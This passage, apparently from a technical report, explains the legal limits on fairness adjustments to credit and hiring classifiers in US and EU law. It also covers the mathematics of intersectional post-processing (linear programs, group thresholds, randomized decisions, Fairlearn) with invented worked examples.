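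Suppose the lender found an attribute-blind rule that, like its separate thresholds, approved 78% of majority applicants and 65% of minority applicants. Under the appeals court's approach, majority applicants would have little ground to complain, but if the parents win, the lender's purpose might be enough to start a case. The parents' dispute concerns a public body and the Constitution, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could also affect employment law.

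### Positive action in the European Union

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in much the same way. A neutral-looking rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Where this protection applies depends on the attribute. Directive 2000/43 covers ethnic origin at work and in services offered to the public, such as loans, and Directive 2004/113 covers sex in services. Directive 2000/78 covers age, religion, disability and sexual orientation, but only at work. A lender that corrects for sex, ethnicity and age therefore has an EU-wide duty not to discriminate on the first two, but its duty on age depends on national law.

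Under the test, a practice must not go further than necessary, so both the size of the disparity and what the company would lose by reducing it matter. *Matching Code and Law* (2017) therefore recommends methods that let a company adjust the degree of group fairness gradually. In post-processing, a lender can tighten the tolerance in steps and record what it loses at each step.

Separate thresholds are direct discrimination against whoever faces the higher one, and EU law rarely accepts a justification for that. In Test-Achats (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds. The main exception is positive action, which covers measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. EU equality directives let member states adopt such measures, and some states also let private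 organisations adopt them, as Germany does in section 5 of its General Equal Treatment Act.

The Court is stricter about positive action the more firmly the measure determines the outcome. In Marschall (1997), it accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men in promotions, provided that each man's individual circumstances could still be considered. In Badeck (2000), it accepted measures further from the final decision, such as reserving training places for women. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* infers that changes to the data or the training are easier to justify than post-processing, which rearranges the final ranking. It also argues that post-processing has an advantage because the developer knows exactly what the new ranking will be, whereas other methods may disadvantage the privileged group more than intended. The paper suggests combining automatic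 adjustment with attention to individual circumstances in particular cases. The lender could, for example, have a loan officer review majority applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Permission to hold the data

Developers need the protected attribute to fit and check the adjustment, even if the resulting rule doesn't use it. American mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race and sex. Regulation B generally stops other lenders from asking for this information, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses when they test their models.

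Employers' demographic data may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual report on workers' race and sex that it has required of larger companies since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The report counts employees rather than applicants, so ending it would not by itself prevent an employer from fitting an adjustment.

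In the EU, the main obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can adjust for them under the ordinary rules on personal data. Article 9 also applies to ethnicity guessed from a surname, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that it protects data that reveal sensitive information indirectly.

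Article 22 of the GDPR bars fully automated decisions with significant effects from relying on special categories of data, except with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restricts automatic thresholds that depend on ethnicity, but not those that depend on sex, which is not a special category. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

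The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that let providers (developers) of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this permission with a new Article 4a, which IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes as an extended legal basis. The European Commission had proposed opening the permission to organisations that only use an AI system, such as a bank that post-processes a vendor's model.

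The conditions remain tight. One, according to DLA Piper, is that the developer cannot achieve the purpose effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for a strict necessity standard and strong safeguards, according to National Law Review. The digital rights group EDRi still complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

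Article 4a is much better suited to fitting an adjustment than to applying it daily. The 2024 version required the developer to delete the data once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended, but a threshold that depends on each applicant's ethnicity needs that data for as long as it is in use. The permission also came well before most of the duties it supports, because the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

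### Claims based on a combination of attributes

American courts at first refused to accept claims that combined protected attributes. In DeGraffenreid v. General Motors (1976), a federal court in Missouri ruled that five Black women could sue over race or over sex, but not over the two together. A federal appeals court disagreed in Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association (1980), holding that an employer that treats Black men and white women fairly can still be discriminating against Black women. Other appeals courts have since accepted combined claims by an Asian woman (1994) and by women over 40 (2020). The Supreme Court has not ruled on such claims. California amended its civil rights laws to cover any combination of protected attributes, effective in 2025.

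Federal guidance on measuring adverse impact still follows a position from 1979, when the agencies behind the hiring guidelines told employers to compare men with women and the races with one another. They did not require employers to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, reasoning that a procedure without adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Fairness gerrymandering is a counterexample to that assumption.

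The Court of Justice, however, held in Parris v. Trinity College Dublin (2016) that age and sexual orientation together do not create a new category of discrimination if there is no discrimination on either ground alone. The case concerned a survivor's pension for a man's same-sex partner. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to adopt into national law by June 2026, does recognise discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, but only in matters of pay.

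New York City's Local Law 144 requires figures for combinations of sex and race. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a ban on using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category, and for each combination of the two, and then an impact ratio for each group:

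$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the overall median. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

If the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, where both sexes and both ethnic groups had an approval rate of 50%, were applying for jobs, the ratios by sex and by ethnicity would all be 1.00. The ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity would be 1.00 for minority men, 0.92 for majority women, 0.78 for majority men and 0.33 for minority women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but minority women make up 5%, so the published table would show their disadvantage. The law sets no pass mark. It also does not require error rates, so an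 audit does not test equal opportunity or equalized odds. Its categories come from the federal workforce report that the EEOC proposes to abolish, so the city may have to define them itself.

### The case for and against separate thresholds

The best legal argument for separate thresholds is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. Suppose that women with a risk score of 0.6 reoffend as often as men with a score of 0.5. A single threshold is then harsher on women, while separate thresholds treat equally risky people alike. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in State v. Loomis (2016), when it allowed the COMPAS tool to take sex into account because this made its predictions more accurate.

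That argument justifies an adjustment only to the extent that the score is wrong, so it does not help the lender in the running example. The lender approves 300 extra minority applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.7, and half of them repay, which is about what their scores predict. The score therefore looks accurate, and the lender needs another justification for lowering the threshold to equalise true positive rates. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts race-based measures, at most, as a remedy for specific instances of past discrimination. *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) argues that courts would probably regard most methods of equalising outcomes or error rates as affirmative action, with a significant likelihood that they violate the principle against classifying people by race.

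A majority applicant rejected under separate thresholds with a score of 0.55 can object that the lender would have approved the same application from a minority applicant, and the lender cannot answer that objection by citing group averages. In City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not charge women higher pension contributions, even though women live longer on average, because Title VII protects individuals. Since the group difference was real, Manhart is also a problem for the accuracy argument.

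American law prohibits using protected attributes in the adjustment for hiring, where the statute explicitly bans different cut-offs for different groups, and probably for lending. An EU lender has somewhat more freedom to use them if national law permits positive action by private companies and someone can review individual cases.

### What each kind of adjustment needs

The legal risk depends partly on when the adjustment uses the attribute. The mathematics of working without it at decision time comes later.

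| Adjustment | Needs the attribute at decision time? | Needs it during fitting? | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each group or intersection | Yes | Yes | Is this disparate treatment, or direct discrimination that positive action can justify? |
| Random changes to yes-or-no predictions, at rates that depend on the group | Yes | Yes | The same, and can the lender give a refused applicant a lawful reason? |
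| Rules that use an estimate of the attribute, for instance from a surname | Only the estimate | Yes, or an estimate | Does acting on an inferred attribute count as acting on the attribute? |
| Attribute-blind rules fitted to narrow gaps between groups | No | Yes | Does the purpose make a neutral rule intentional discrimination? |
| One common threshold, chosen partly for its effect on groups | No | Yes | The same, though everyone with the same score gets the same decision |

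## Computing the adjustment when everyone's group is known

A lender that is allowed to read applicants' protected attributes can treat each intersection of those attributes as a separate group. Sex, race and age then become a single attribute with, say, 40 values, and a method built for one attribute handles all three. Hardt and colleagues developed such a method for two groups and noted that the proof extends to any number. The form of the method depends on whether the base classifier returns scores or only yes or no.

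### The linear program for yes-or-no predictions

For each group g, the lender chooses two probabilities: $p_g$, the chance that a "yes" stays a "yes", and $q_g$, the chance that a "no" becomes a "yes". An applicant who would repay can reach approval in two ways. Either the base classifier approved her and the adjustment keeps the approval, or the classifier rejected her and the adjustment reverses the rejection. The same goes for an applicant who would default. The group's new true positive rate $t_g$ and new false positive rate $f_g$ are therefore

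$$t_g=p_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g+q_g\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_g),\qquad f_g=p_g\,\mathrm{FPR}_g+q_g\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}_g)$$

The adjustment sees only the prediction and the group, so it reverses a repayer's rejection exactly as often as a defaulter's.

The lender also has to say what it wants to minimize. Let $r_g$ be the share of all applicants who belong to g and repay, and $d_g$ the share who belong to g and default. If refusing a repayer costs $c_R$ and approving a defaulter costs $c_D$, the expected loss is

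$$L=\sum_g\bigl[c_R\,r_g\,(1-t_g)+c_D\,d_g\,f_g\bigr]$$

With both costs set to 1, this is the error rate.

The old rates and the shares are fixed numbers that the lender estimates from past cases. Only $p_g$ and $q_g$ are unknown, and they never multiply each other, so the new rates and the loss are linear in them. If the fairness requirement is also linear, the problem is a linear program, and standard software finds the exact optimum. Forty intersections give 80 unknowns, which is a small problem for such software.

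| Requirement | Constraint, for every pair of groups g and h |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds among intersections | $t_g=t_h$ and $f_g=f_h$ |
| The same with tolerance δ | $-\delta\le t_g-t_h\le\delta$ and $-\delta\le f_g-f_h\le\delta$ |
| The same with a limit on ratios | $t_g\le e^{\varepsilon}t_h$ and $f_g\le e^{\varepsilon}f_h$ |
| Equalized odds attribute by attribute | The weighted average of $t_g$ over the men's groups equals that over the women's groups, and likewise for $f_g$ and for each other attribute |

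Multiplying both sides of the constraint by the ratio's denominator makes it linear. Morina and colleagues use this to prove that their intersectional versions of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all fit into a linear program. A lender can impose several of them together, each with its own limit. Predictive parity is harder to include because the share of approved applicants who repay is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change, and the groups' common value is not known in advance. The lender can make the constraint linear by fixing that value, say at 90%, and then repeat the calculation for other values.

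### Four groups, worked through

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in four groups (the numbers are again invented). Half of each group would repay, and the base classifier wrongly approves 20% of defaulters in every group. It differs between groups only in how many repayers it recognises:

| | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
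| TPR | 80% | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| TPR minus FPR | 60 points | 55 points | 50 points | 40 points |

The last row, which can go by the name of the group's margin, makes it possible to solve the program by hand. Subtracting the two formulas for the new rates gives

$$t_g-f_g=(p_g-q_g)\,(\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_g)$$

No adjustment can widen a group's margin, because $p_g-q_g$ cannot exceed 1. Half of each group repays, so accuracy is 50% plus half the average margin across all applicants. Before any adjustment, accuracy is 77.25%.

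Equalized odds among the four intersections gives every group the same TPR and the same FPR, and so the same margin. The common margin cannot exceed the 40 points of minority women, which limits accuracy to 70%. The lender reaches this limit by leaving minority women's predictions alone and moving everyone else to their rates, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20%. For majority men, this means solving

$$0.8\,p+0.2\,q=0.6,\qquad 0.2\,p+0.8\,q=0.2$$

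The solution is p = 73.3% and q = 6.7%. The lender randomly cancels about 53 of the 200 approvals among majority men and randomly approves about 13 of the 200 it had rejected. The second step, though counterintuitive, is needed because cancelling approvals also lowers the FPR, and equalized odds requires majority men who would default to get loans as often as minority women who would default.

Equalized odds attribute by attribute is a weaker requirement. The minority as a whole must have the same rates as the majority as a whole. Two thirds of the minority are men and one third women, so its margin is at most 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 40 = 46.7 points. The majority has to match that, which limits accuracy to 73.3%. To reach this limit, the lender leaves both minority groups unchanged, giving the minority a TPR of 66.7%. Men and women must then each have a TPR of 66.7%. Minority men, at 70%, make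 up a third of the men, so majority men must come down to 65%. Minority women, at 60%, make up a quarter of the women, so majority women end up at 68.9%.

| | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal among intersections** | | | | |
| "Yes" kept | 73.3% | 78.2% | 84.0% | 100% |
| "No" reversed | 6.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0% |
| New TPR | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
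| **Equal attribute by attribute** | | | | |
| "Yes" kept | 80.0% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| "No" reversed | 5.0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| New TPR | 65.0% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The FPR stays at 20% throughout. The attribute-by-attribute solution still leaves a 10-point gap between minority men and minority women, half the largest gap in the original predictions.

Minority women gain nothing under either requirement. The classifier rejected 60 of them, of whom 20 would repay and 40 would not, and the lender can't tell them apart from a yes-or-no prediction. If it approved some of the 60 at random, it would add two defaulters for every repayer, on average. That would narrow the group's margin, and every other group would then have to match it. The adjustment with the lowest loss therefore reaches equality by worsening the predictions for other people, which philosophers call levelling down.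 Under the intersectional requirement, about 73 fewer repayers get loans than before, while the number of defaulters who get them is unchanged.

### What happens if the costs or the criterion change

Equal opportunity among intersections drops the requirement on the FPR. Its most accurate solution gives all four groups a TPR of 75%, and overall accuracy falls only to 74.9%. The lender reaches 75% for minority women by approving 37.5% of the rejected ones at random, which adds 7 or 8 repayers and 15 defaulters on average and raises their FPR to 50%. Minority women get more loans this way, but two thirds of the extra loans go to women who will default, and a default can harm the borrower as well as the lender.

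The costs of the two kinds of error matter at least as much. Suppose that approving a defaulter costs 3.2 times as much as refusing a repayer, which is not extreme for a lender. The approved majority men include four repayers for each defaulter, so lending to them still makes money, as does lending to majority women and minority men. Among approved minority women the ratio is three to one, so lending to them loses money. Equalized odds requires every group to have error rates that minority women can reach, and at those rates at most three repayers get loans for each defaulter. The optimal solution is then to refuse all 1,000 applicants, which satisfies equalized odds. If refusing a repayer instead costs more than twice as much as approving a defaulter, the optimal solution is to approve everyone.

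*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extended the linear program to predictions with more than two possible outcomes and tested it on 117 synthetic datasets with two or three groups and three outcomes. When the program minimized the plain error rate, 30% of the solutions never predicted at least one of the outcomes. Weighting each error by the rarity of its combination of group and true outcome reduced this to 0.2%, but with three groups it also lowered overall accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average compared with the unweighted version. Because a useless classifier can also show zero disparity, it is worth inspecting the solution itself before deploying it.

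### The coin toss is part of the solution

The lender has to draw each decision at random with the calculated probability. Rounding to avoid randomness would turn a 73.3% chance of keeping an approval into a certainty. Putzel and Lee warn that rounding destroys the fairness guarantee and can simply return the original predictions. This happens in the four-group example, because every probability of keeping a "yes" is above one half and every probability of reversing a "no" is below it. Rounding therefore restores all of the base classifier's predictions, along with the 20-point gap.

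The program guarantees equality only for the rates the lender gave it. Putzel and Lee applied it to four real datasets with two groups each, and the disparity was always zero on the data used to solve the program. They then solved it on 80% of each dataset and tested the result on the rest. On bar exam results for 22,406 people, the disparity between white and non-white candidates still fell from 0.11 to 0.01, but the disparity increased on the other three datasets, which had between 1,490 and 5,875 records. The smallest dataset also had the most outcomes, five weight categories, so the program had to set 50 probabilities, and accuracy on the held-out data fell from 78% to 41%. A yes-or-no decision with 16 intersections needs 32 probabilities, and the data for each pair comes from only one intersection.

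### A threshold for each intersection

If the base classifier returns scores, the lender can reverse the decisions closest to the threshold instead of drawing lots among all rejected applicants. For equal opportunity, it picks a target TPR and sets each intersection's threshold where that group reaches the target. The target determines every threshold, so the lender has to search for only one number, however many groups there are. Hardt and colleagues show for two groups that the cost of the best solution is a convex function of the target, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. The lender can therefore compare the cost at two targets, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat until the range is small. Demographic parity works the same way with a target approval rate.

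The method changes only slightly if TPRs may differ by up to 5 points. The lender tries bands such as 70% to 75%. Within each band, it can choose the lowest-loss threshold for each intersection separately, because the total loss is a sum over groups. It then keeps the band with the lowest total. Trying every combination of thresholds would be infeasible, since 100 candidates in each of 16 intersections make $10^{32}$ combinations.

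Requiring fairness for each attribute separately does not set a common target for all intersections of those attributes. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) also characterise the most accurate rule for this case in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*. Its thresholds are additive, with a separate adjustment for each attribute.

Equalized odds is harder because each group has only one threshold with which to match both the TPR and the FPR of the other groups. Two groups have two thresholds and two equations, one for the TPR and one for the FPR. Four groups have four thresholds and six equations, and 40 groups have 40 thresholds and 78 equations. On a plot, the thresholds must put all groups at the same point, so all their ROC curves must pass through it. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) points out that two curves may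 well cross somewhere, but that more than two are highly unlikely to all cross at the same point. The curves always meet at two corners of the plot, where the lender approves everybody or nobody.

Hardt and colleagues solve this with two thresholds per group. Applicants above the upper threshold get a loan, those below the lower one do not, and those in between get one with a probability set for their group. These three numbers are enough to reach any point between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal. All groups can then have the same true and false positive rates, at a point on the lowest curve, and the group with that curve needs only one threshold. Small and colleagues computed such a rule for four racial groups in the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. Hispanic applicants had the lowest curve at the chosen point and got a single threshold of 30 on a scale from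 0 to 100. The other three groups each got two thresholds, with random decisions for scores in between.

### Four procedures and a test on census data

Morina and colleagues combine thresholds and coin tosses in a single rule. For each intersection, the rule compares the score with a threshold, then keeps a "yes" or reverses a "no" with probabilities like those in the linear program. Each intersection therefore has a threshold and two probabilities, and their four procedures differ in which of these the developer can choose. *Randomization only* is the linear program, for a classifier without scores. *Deterministic* post-processing chooses the thresholds and uses no coin tosses. The *sequential* procedure takes the thresholds that would be most accurate without a fairness requirement, then solves the linear program for the probabilities. The *overall* procedure searches for thresholds and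 probabilities together, solving a linear program for every set of thresholds it tries.

They also give a condition under which changing predictions at random can improve accuracy. If both types of error count equally, the condition is that some group's positive or negative predictions are wrong more often than right. Otherwise, random changes can only reduce accuracy, and the sole reason to make them is fairness.

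Morina and colleagues tested the procedures on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 American census used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The protected attributes were sex, age (up to 50 or over 50) and race. They merged the two smallest of the five race categories, which left 16 intersections. The base classifier was a gradient-boosted tree model. They required equalized odds, which they measured by the largest ratio between any two groups' rates.

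| Rule | Error rate, training data | Error rate, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate thresholds, no fairness requirement | 14.12% | 14.65% |
| Randomization only | 14.23% | 14.70% |
| Deterministic | 15.40% | 15.78% |
| Sequential | 14.15% | 14.70% |
| Overall | 14.17% | 14.64% |

Three of the four procedures hardly lost any accuracy, but they had to meet only a loose limit. The original classifier had ε = 8.14 for the FPR, so the highest FPR in any intersection was about 3,400 times the lowest, which is possible only if some intersection had practically no false positives. The researchers aimed to divide this ratio by 400, which gives ε ≤ 2.15 and allows a ratio of up to $e^{2.15}$, or about 8.6. A classifier that wrongly labels 1% of one group and 8% of another as high earners would pass. The 80 percent rule corresponds to a ratio of 1.25. All four procedures met the limit on the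 training data according to the simplest estimate, but the limit lay inside the confidence intervals of the other two estimates, so it is uncertain whether the procedures really met it. The experiment shows that removing the most extreme ratios can take away little accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how much accuracy would be lost by bringing the rates close to equality.

The deterministic procedure did worst, adding 1.3 points to the error rate on the training data. Some of that increase comes from not randomizing, but some may come from a failure to find the best thresholds. The loss changes in jumps as the thresholds move, so the usual optimization methods don't work, and the researchers used approximate ones. The search for the overall procedure must have missed a better solution, because that procedure could have chosen the same thresholds and probabilities as the sequential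 one, yet its error rate on the training data was slightly higher.

The linear program left predictions unchanged in more than half of the intersections, but in at least one small intersection it changed every positive prediction to negative and 9% of the negative predictions to positive. In a lending decision, members of that group could get a loan only if the model had first rejected them. Morina and colleagues report that the base classifier was wrong more often than right in one small intersection, and they consider the adjustment useful for finding such faults. A developer who finds one would do better to repair or replace the model for that group than to deploy the adjusted predictions.

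### The objection to deciding by chance

Small and colleagues use the credit scores to show how the lottery affects individuals. A white applicant with a score of 25 and one with 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. Black applicants in their own middle band have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has at any score, and no black applicant has a 50% chance.

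These three complaints are not equally strong. The jump at 25 is a weak argument against randomization because an ordinary threshold has a larger jump. It takes an applicant's chance from 0% to 100% at a single score, whereas the rule for white applicants gets there in two steps of 50 percentage points.

In response to the complaint about unequal odds, Small and colleagues propose a criterion called equalised individual odds, under which any chance available to one group must be available to every other group at some score. They call the criterion relatively weak. It would permit a rule that offers both groups every chance from 0% to 100% but requires far higher scores from one of them.

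Ignoring the score within the band is the most serious of the three. A lottery is easy to defend among people the lender cannot tell apart, but harder to defend when their risks differ by a factor of 6.6. The same problem arises in criminal justice, where Small and colleagues combined race and sex into four groups and equalized the odds of COMPAS risk ratings. White men with scores from 24 to 41 each had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, even though those at the top of that range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom.

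Small and colleagues keep the lottery between the two thresholds but make the chance of approval rise with the score, along a smooth curve from 0% to 100%. They choose the thresholds and the curve so that equalized odds still holds. On the credit data, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 became between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with a score of 25, depending on the shape of the curve, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. On the COMPAS data, which has four intersections, accuracy stayed at about 67.5%.

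This answers the complaint about the ignored score with almost no loss of performance, and it gives every group access to the same range of odds. But it limits sudden changes less than the word "smooth" suggests. The method guarantees only that the curve has a finite slope, which must be steeper when the thresholds are closer together. One extra point of credit score could still raise a black applicant's chance of a loan by up to 22 percentage points with the simplest curve and up to 9 with the gentlest. Two applicants with the same score and group can also still get different decisions by chance.

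A lender that finds this unacceptable must settle for either equal opportunity, where one threshold per group is enough, or equalized odds with a tolerance wide enough for fixed thresholds to meet. If it keeps the lottery, it should at least draw only once for each applicant and record the result, so that nobody can improve their chances by applying again.

### How Fairlearn handles several attributes

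Most developers will meet these methods through software. The best-known tool is Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which implements the method of Hardt and colleagues. According to Fairlearn's early documentation, the tool accepted only one column of protected attributes, but this restriction no longer appears in later documentation. If a developer now supplies columns for sex, race and age, the package joins each person's values into one label and treats every distinct label as a group.

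Supplying several attributes therefore requests intersectional fairness, even if the developer didn't intend it. Fairlearn lists no option for requesting equality by sex and, separately, by race. A developer can combine selected attributes into one column beforehand, such as the ten combinations of sex and race, but then age is not protected.

The notes to Fairlearn's *v0.6.2* describe a bug in joining labels that affected attributes with long names. The package cut the joined labels off at a certain length and merged any groups whose labels were identical up to that point. Counting the groups in the fitted rule is a quick way to catch such errors, and it also reveals any intersection missing from the data. The package's measuring tools mark these intersections explicitly, displaying "NaN" (not a number) for any without members, according to Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups*.

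The optimizer randomizes more often than it would in theory. Hardt and colleagues need no randomization for equal opportunity, but they assume continuous ROC curves, and real data contain a limited number of scores. In an intersection with 50 repayers, the TPR moves in steps of at least 2 percentage points, so it will rarely match another group's exactly. The software closes the difference by choosing at random between two neighbouring thresholds. In Fairlearn's example, which predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital, women with scores from 0.096 to 0.110 have a 37% chance of a positive prediction. That range is narrow, so few people are likely to fall in it.

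Chance plays a much larger part in the adjustment for equalized odds. When a group's ROC curve lies above the chosen point, Fairlearn lowers the group's performance to that point by replacing the score with a biased coin toss for a random share of its members. In the example with six racial categories, this happens to 44.5% of Asian patients, for whom the score works best, and to 31.1% of Hispanic patients. The coin comes up positive 51.1% of the time, so an Asian patient with the lowest score still has a 23% chance of a positive prediction, while a patient with the lowest score in the category labelled "Other" has none. The two-threshold rule of Hardt and colleagues could give these groups the same error rates while confining chance to a middle band of scores. Fairlearn's version applies it to every member of the group, including those with very high or very low scores. Fairlearn's guide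 warns that giving everyone in a group a base probability of a positive prediction is unacceptable in some applications.

For years, the package aimed to equalize rates exactly. Version 0.13.0 added a tolerance, the largest difference permitted across all groups, but not for equalized odds, the criterion that would benefit most. Developers also cannot weight the two types of error separately. Under equalized odds, they can choose only between accuracy and balanced accuracy, which gives positives and negatives equal weight.

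Another open-source package, error-parity, fills both gaps. According to Social Foundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, it accepts a tolerance for equalized odds, separate costs for false positives and false negatives, and any number of groups. It solves a linear program over the groups' ROC curves, so it avoids the approximate search that Morina and colleagues needed. The developer has to number the groups first, which for several attributes means listing the intersections by hand.

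## Enforcing fairness attribute by attribute, with or without knowing the attributes

A lender may want equal approval rates between the sexes and, separately, between ethnic groups. It can't set the threshold for each combination of sex and ethnicity independently, because the approval rate for women depends on the thresholds for women of every ethnicity. Yang and colleagues (2025) derive the most accurate rule that meets both requirements, whether or not the lender knows an applicant's sex and ethnicity.

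### Deriving the most accurate rule

The Bayes-optimal fair classifier is the most accurate rule that meets the fairness requirement when the true probabilities are known. Let η(x) be the true probability that an applicant with features x will repay, and f(x) the chance that the rule approves this applicant. Approving a defaulter costs c and refusing a repayer costs 1 − c. Approving the applicant instead of refusing changes the expected cost by

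$$c\,(1-\eta(x))-(1-c)\,\eta(x)=c-\eta(x)$$

Without a fairness requirement, the lender should therefore approve everyone whose η(x) exceeds c. Setting c = 0.5 weights both errors equally. The running example's threshold of 0.7 suits a lender that loses 2⅓ times as much when a borrower defaults as when it refuses someone who would have repaid.

Demographic parity, attribute by attribute, restricts the approval rate of each sex, each ethnic group and so on. Write $g_{k,a}(x)$ for the probability that an applicant with features x has value a of attribute k, and $\pi_{k,a}$ for that group's share of all applicants. The group's approval rate is an average over applicants in which each one counts in proportion to the probability of belonging to the group:

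$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A_k=a)=E\!\left[f(X)\,\frac{g_{k,a}(X)}{\pi_{k,a}}\right]$$

Yang and colleagues require each of these rates to be within δ of the overall approval rate. Two groups can then differ by up to 2δ, so a lender that will accept a gap of 10 points between any two groups can set δ to 5 points.

The next step attaches a multiplier $\lambda_{k,a}$ to each value of each attribute. It works like a price on the distance between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. The lender minimises

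$$E\bigl[(c-\eta(X))f(X)\bigr]+\sum_{k,a}\lambda_{k,a}\bigl[P(\hat Y=1\mid A_k=a)-P(\hat Y=1)\bigr]$$

A positive multiplier lowers the group's rate and a negative one raises it. If a group stays strictly inside the tolerance, its multiplier is zero. Both the cost and the requirement are linear in f, and Yang and colleagues use this to prove that suitable multipliers exist for any tolerance.

Every term is an average over applicants, so the lender can minimise the whole expression one person at a time. The part that concerns an applicant with features x is

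$$f(x)\left[c-\eta(x)+\sum_{k,a}\lambda_{k,a}\left(\frac{g_{k,a}(x)}{\pi_{k,a}}-1\right)\right]$$

If the square bracket is negative, approval lowers the total, and otherwise refusal is at least as good. An applicant's probabilities of being in each group add up to 1 for each attribute, which allows a simpler form. With $s_{k,a}=\lambda_{k,a}/\pi_{k,a}-\sum_b\lambda_{k,b}$, the lender approves if

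$$\eta(x)>c+\sum_k\sum_a g_{k,a}(x)\,s_{k,a}$$

The threshold is the base value c plus the sum of the groups' shifts, each weighted by the probability that the applicant belongs to that group.

### One shift for sex, one for ethnicity

If the lender knows an applicant's attributes, each probability $g_{k,a}(x)$ is either 1 or 0. The threshold becomes

$$t=c+s_{\text{sex}}+s_{\text{race}}+s_{\text{age}}$$

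For attributes with 2, 5 and 4 values, 11 shifts replace the 40 thresholds of an intersectional rule. The formula makes the shifts for each attribute average to zero across all applicants, so the other shifts for that attribute determine the last one, and only eight of the 11 are free.

In this invented example, a lender with c = 0.5 has four groups of 250 applicants each, and each group's scores are spread evenly over the range shown.

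| | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | 0.40–0.90 | 0.35–0.85 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.10–0.60 |
| Approved at 0.50 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Shift for sex | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Shift for ethnicity | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| New threshold | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Approved at new threshold | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

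With a single threshold, the lender approves 55% of all applicants. It approves 65% of men and 45% of women, and 75% of the ethnic majority and 35% of the minority. Raising a group's threshold by 0.01 lowers its approval rate by 2 points. Men are 10 points above the overall rate, so their shift is +0.05, and the majority is 20 points above it, so its shift is +0.10. The shifts are this easy to calculate only because the groups are the same size and their scores are equally spread. After the adjustment, the approval rate is 55% for men, women, the majority and the minority.

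Expected accuracy falls from 65.25% to 62.75%. If the lender allows a gap of 10 points between the sexes and between the ethnic groups, the thresholds are 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40, and accuracy is 64%. Half of the loss comes from closing the last 10 points of the gap. Equality among all four intersections would need thresholds of 0.625, 0.575, 0.475 and 0.325, and accuracy would be 62.6%, barely less than under the attribute-by-attribute rule.

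Meeting the stricter requirement sacrifices little here because most of the disparity is additive. The interaction test of Kanubala and Valera, which adds the approval rates of majority men and minority women and subtracts those of majority women and minority men, gives −20 points both before and after the additive adjustment. Separate shifts for sex and ethnicity can't change this figure when approval rates move in proportion to thresholds. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, all the shifts are zero, so the rule leaves the predictions unchanged.

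Thresholds are additive only for demographic parity. For equal opportunity, the weight on each correction is the probability that the applicant belongs to the group *and* would repay. That probability is proportional to the score, so with known attributes the corrections $v$ multiply the score, and the threshold is

$$t=\frac{c}{1-v_{\text{sex}}-v_{\text{race}}-v_{\text{age}}}$$

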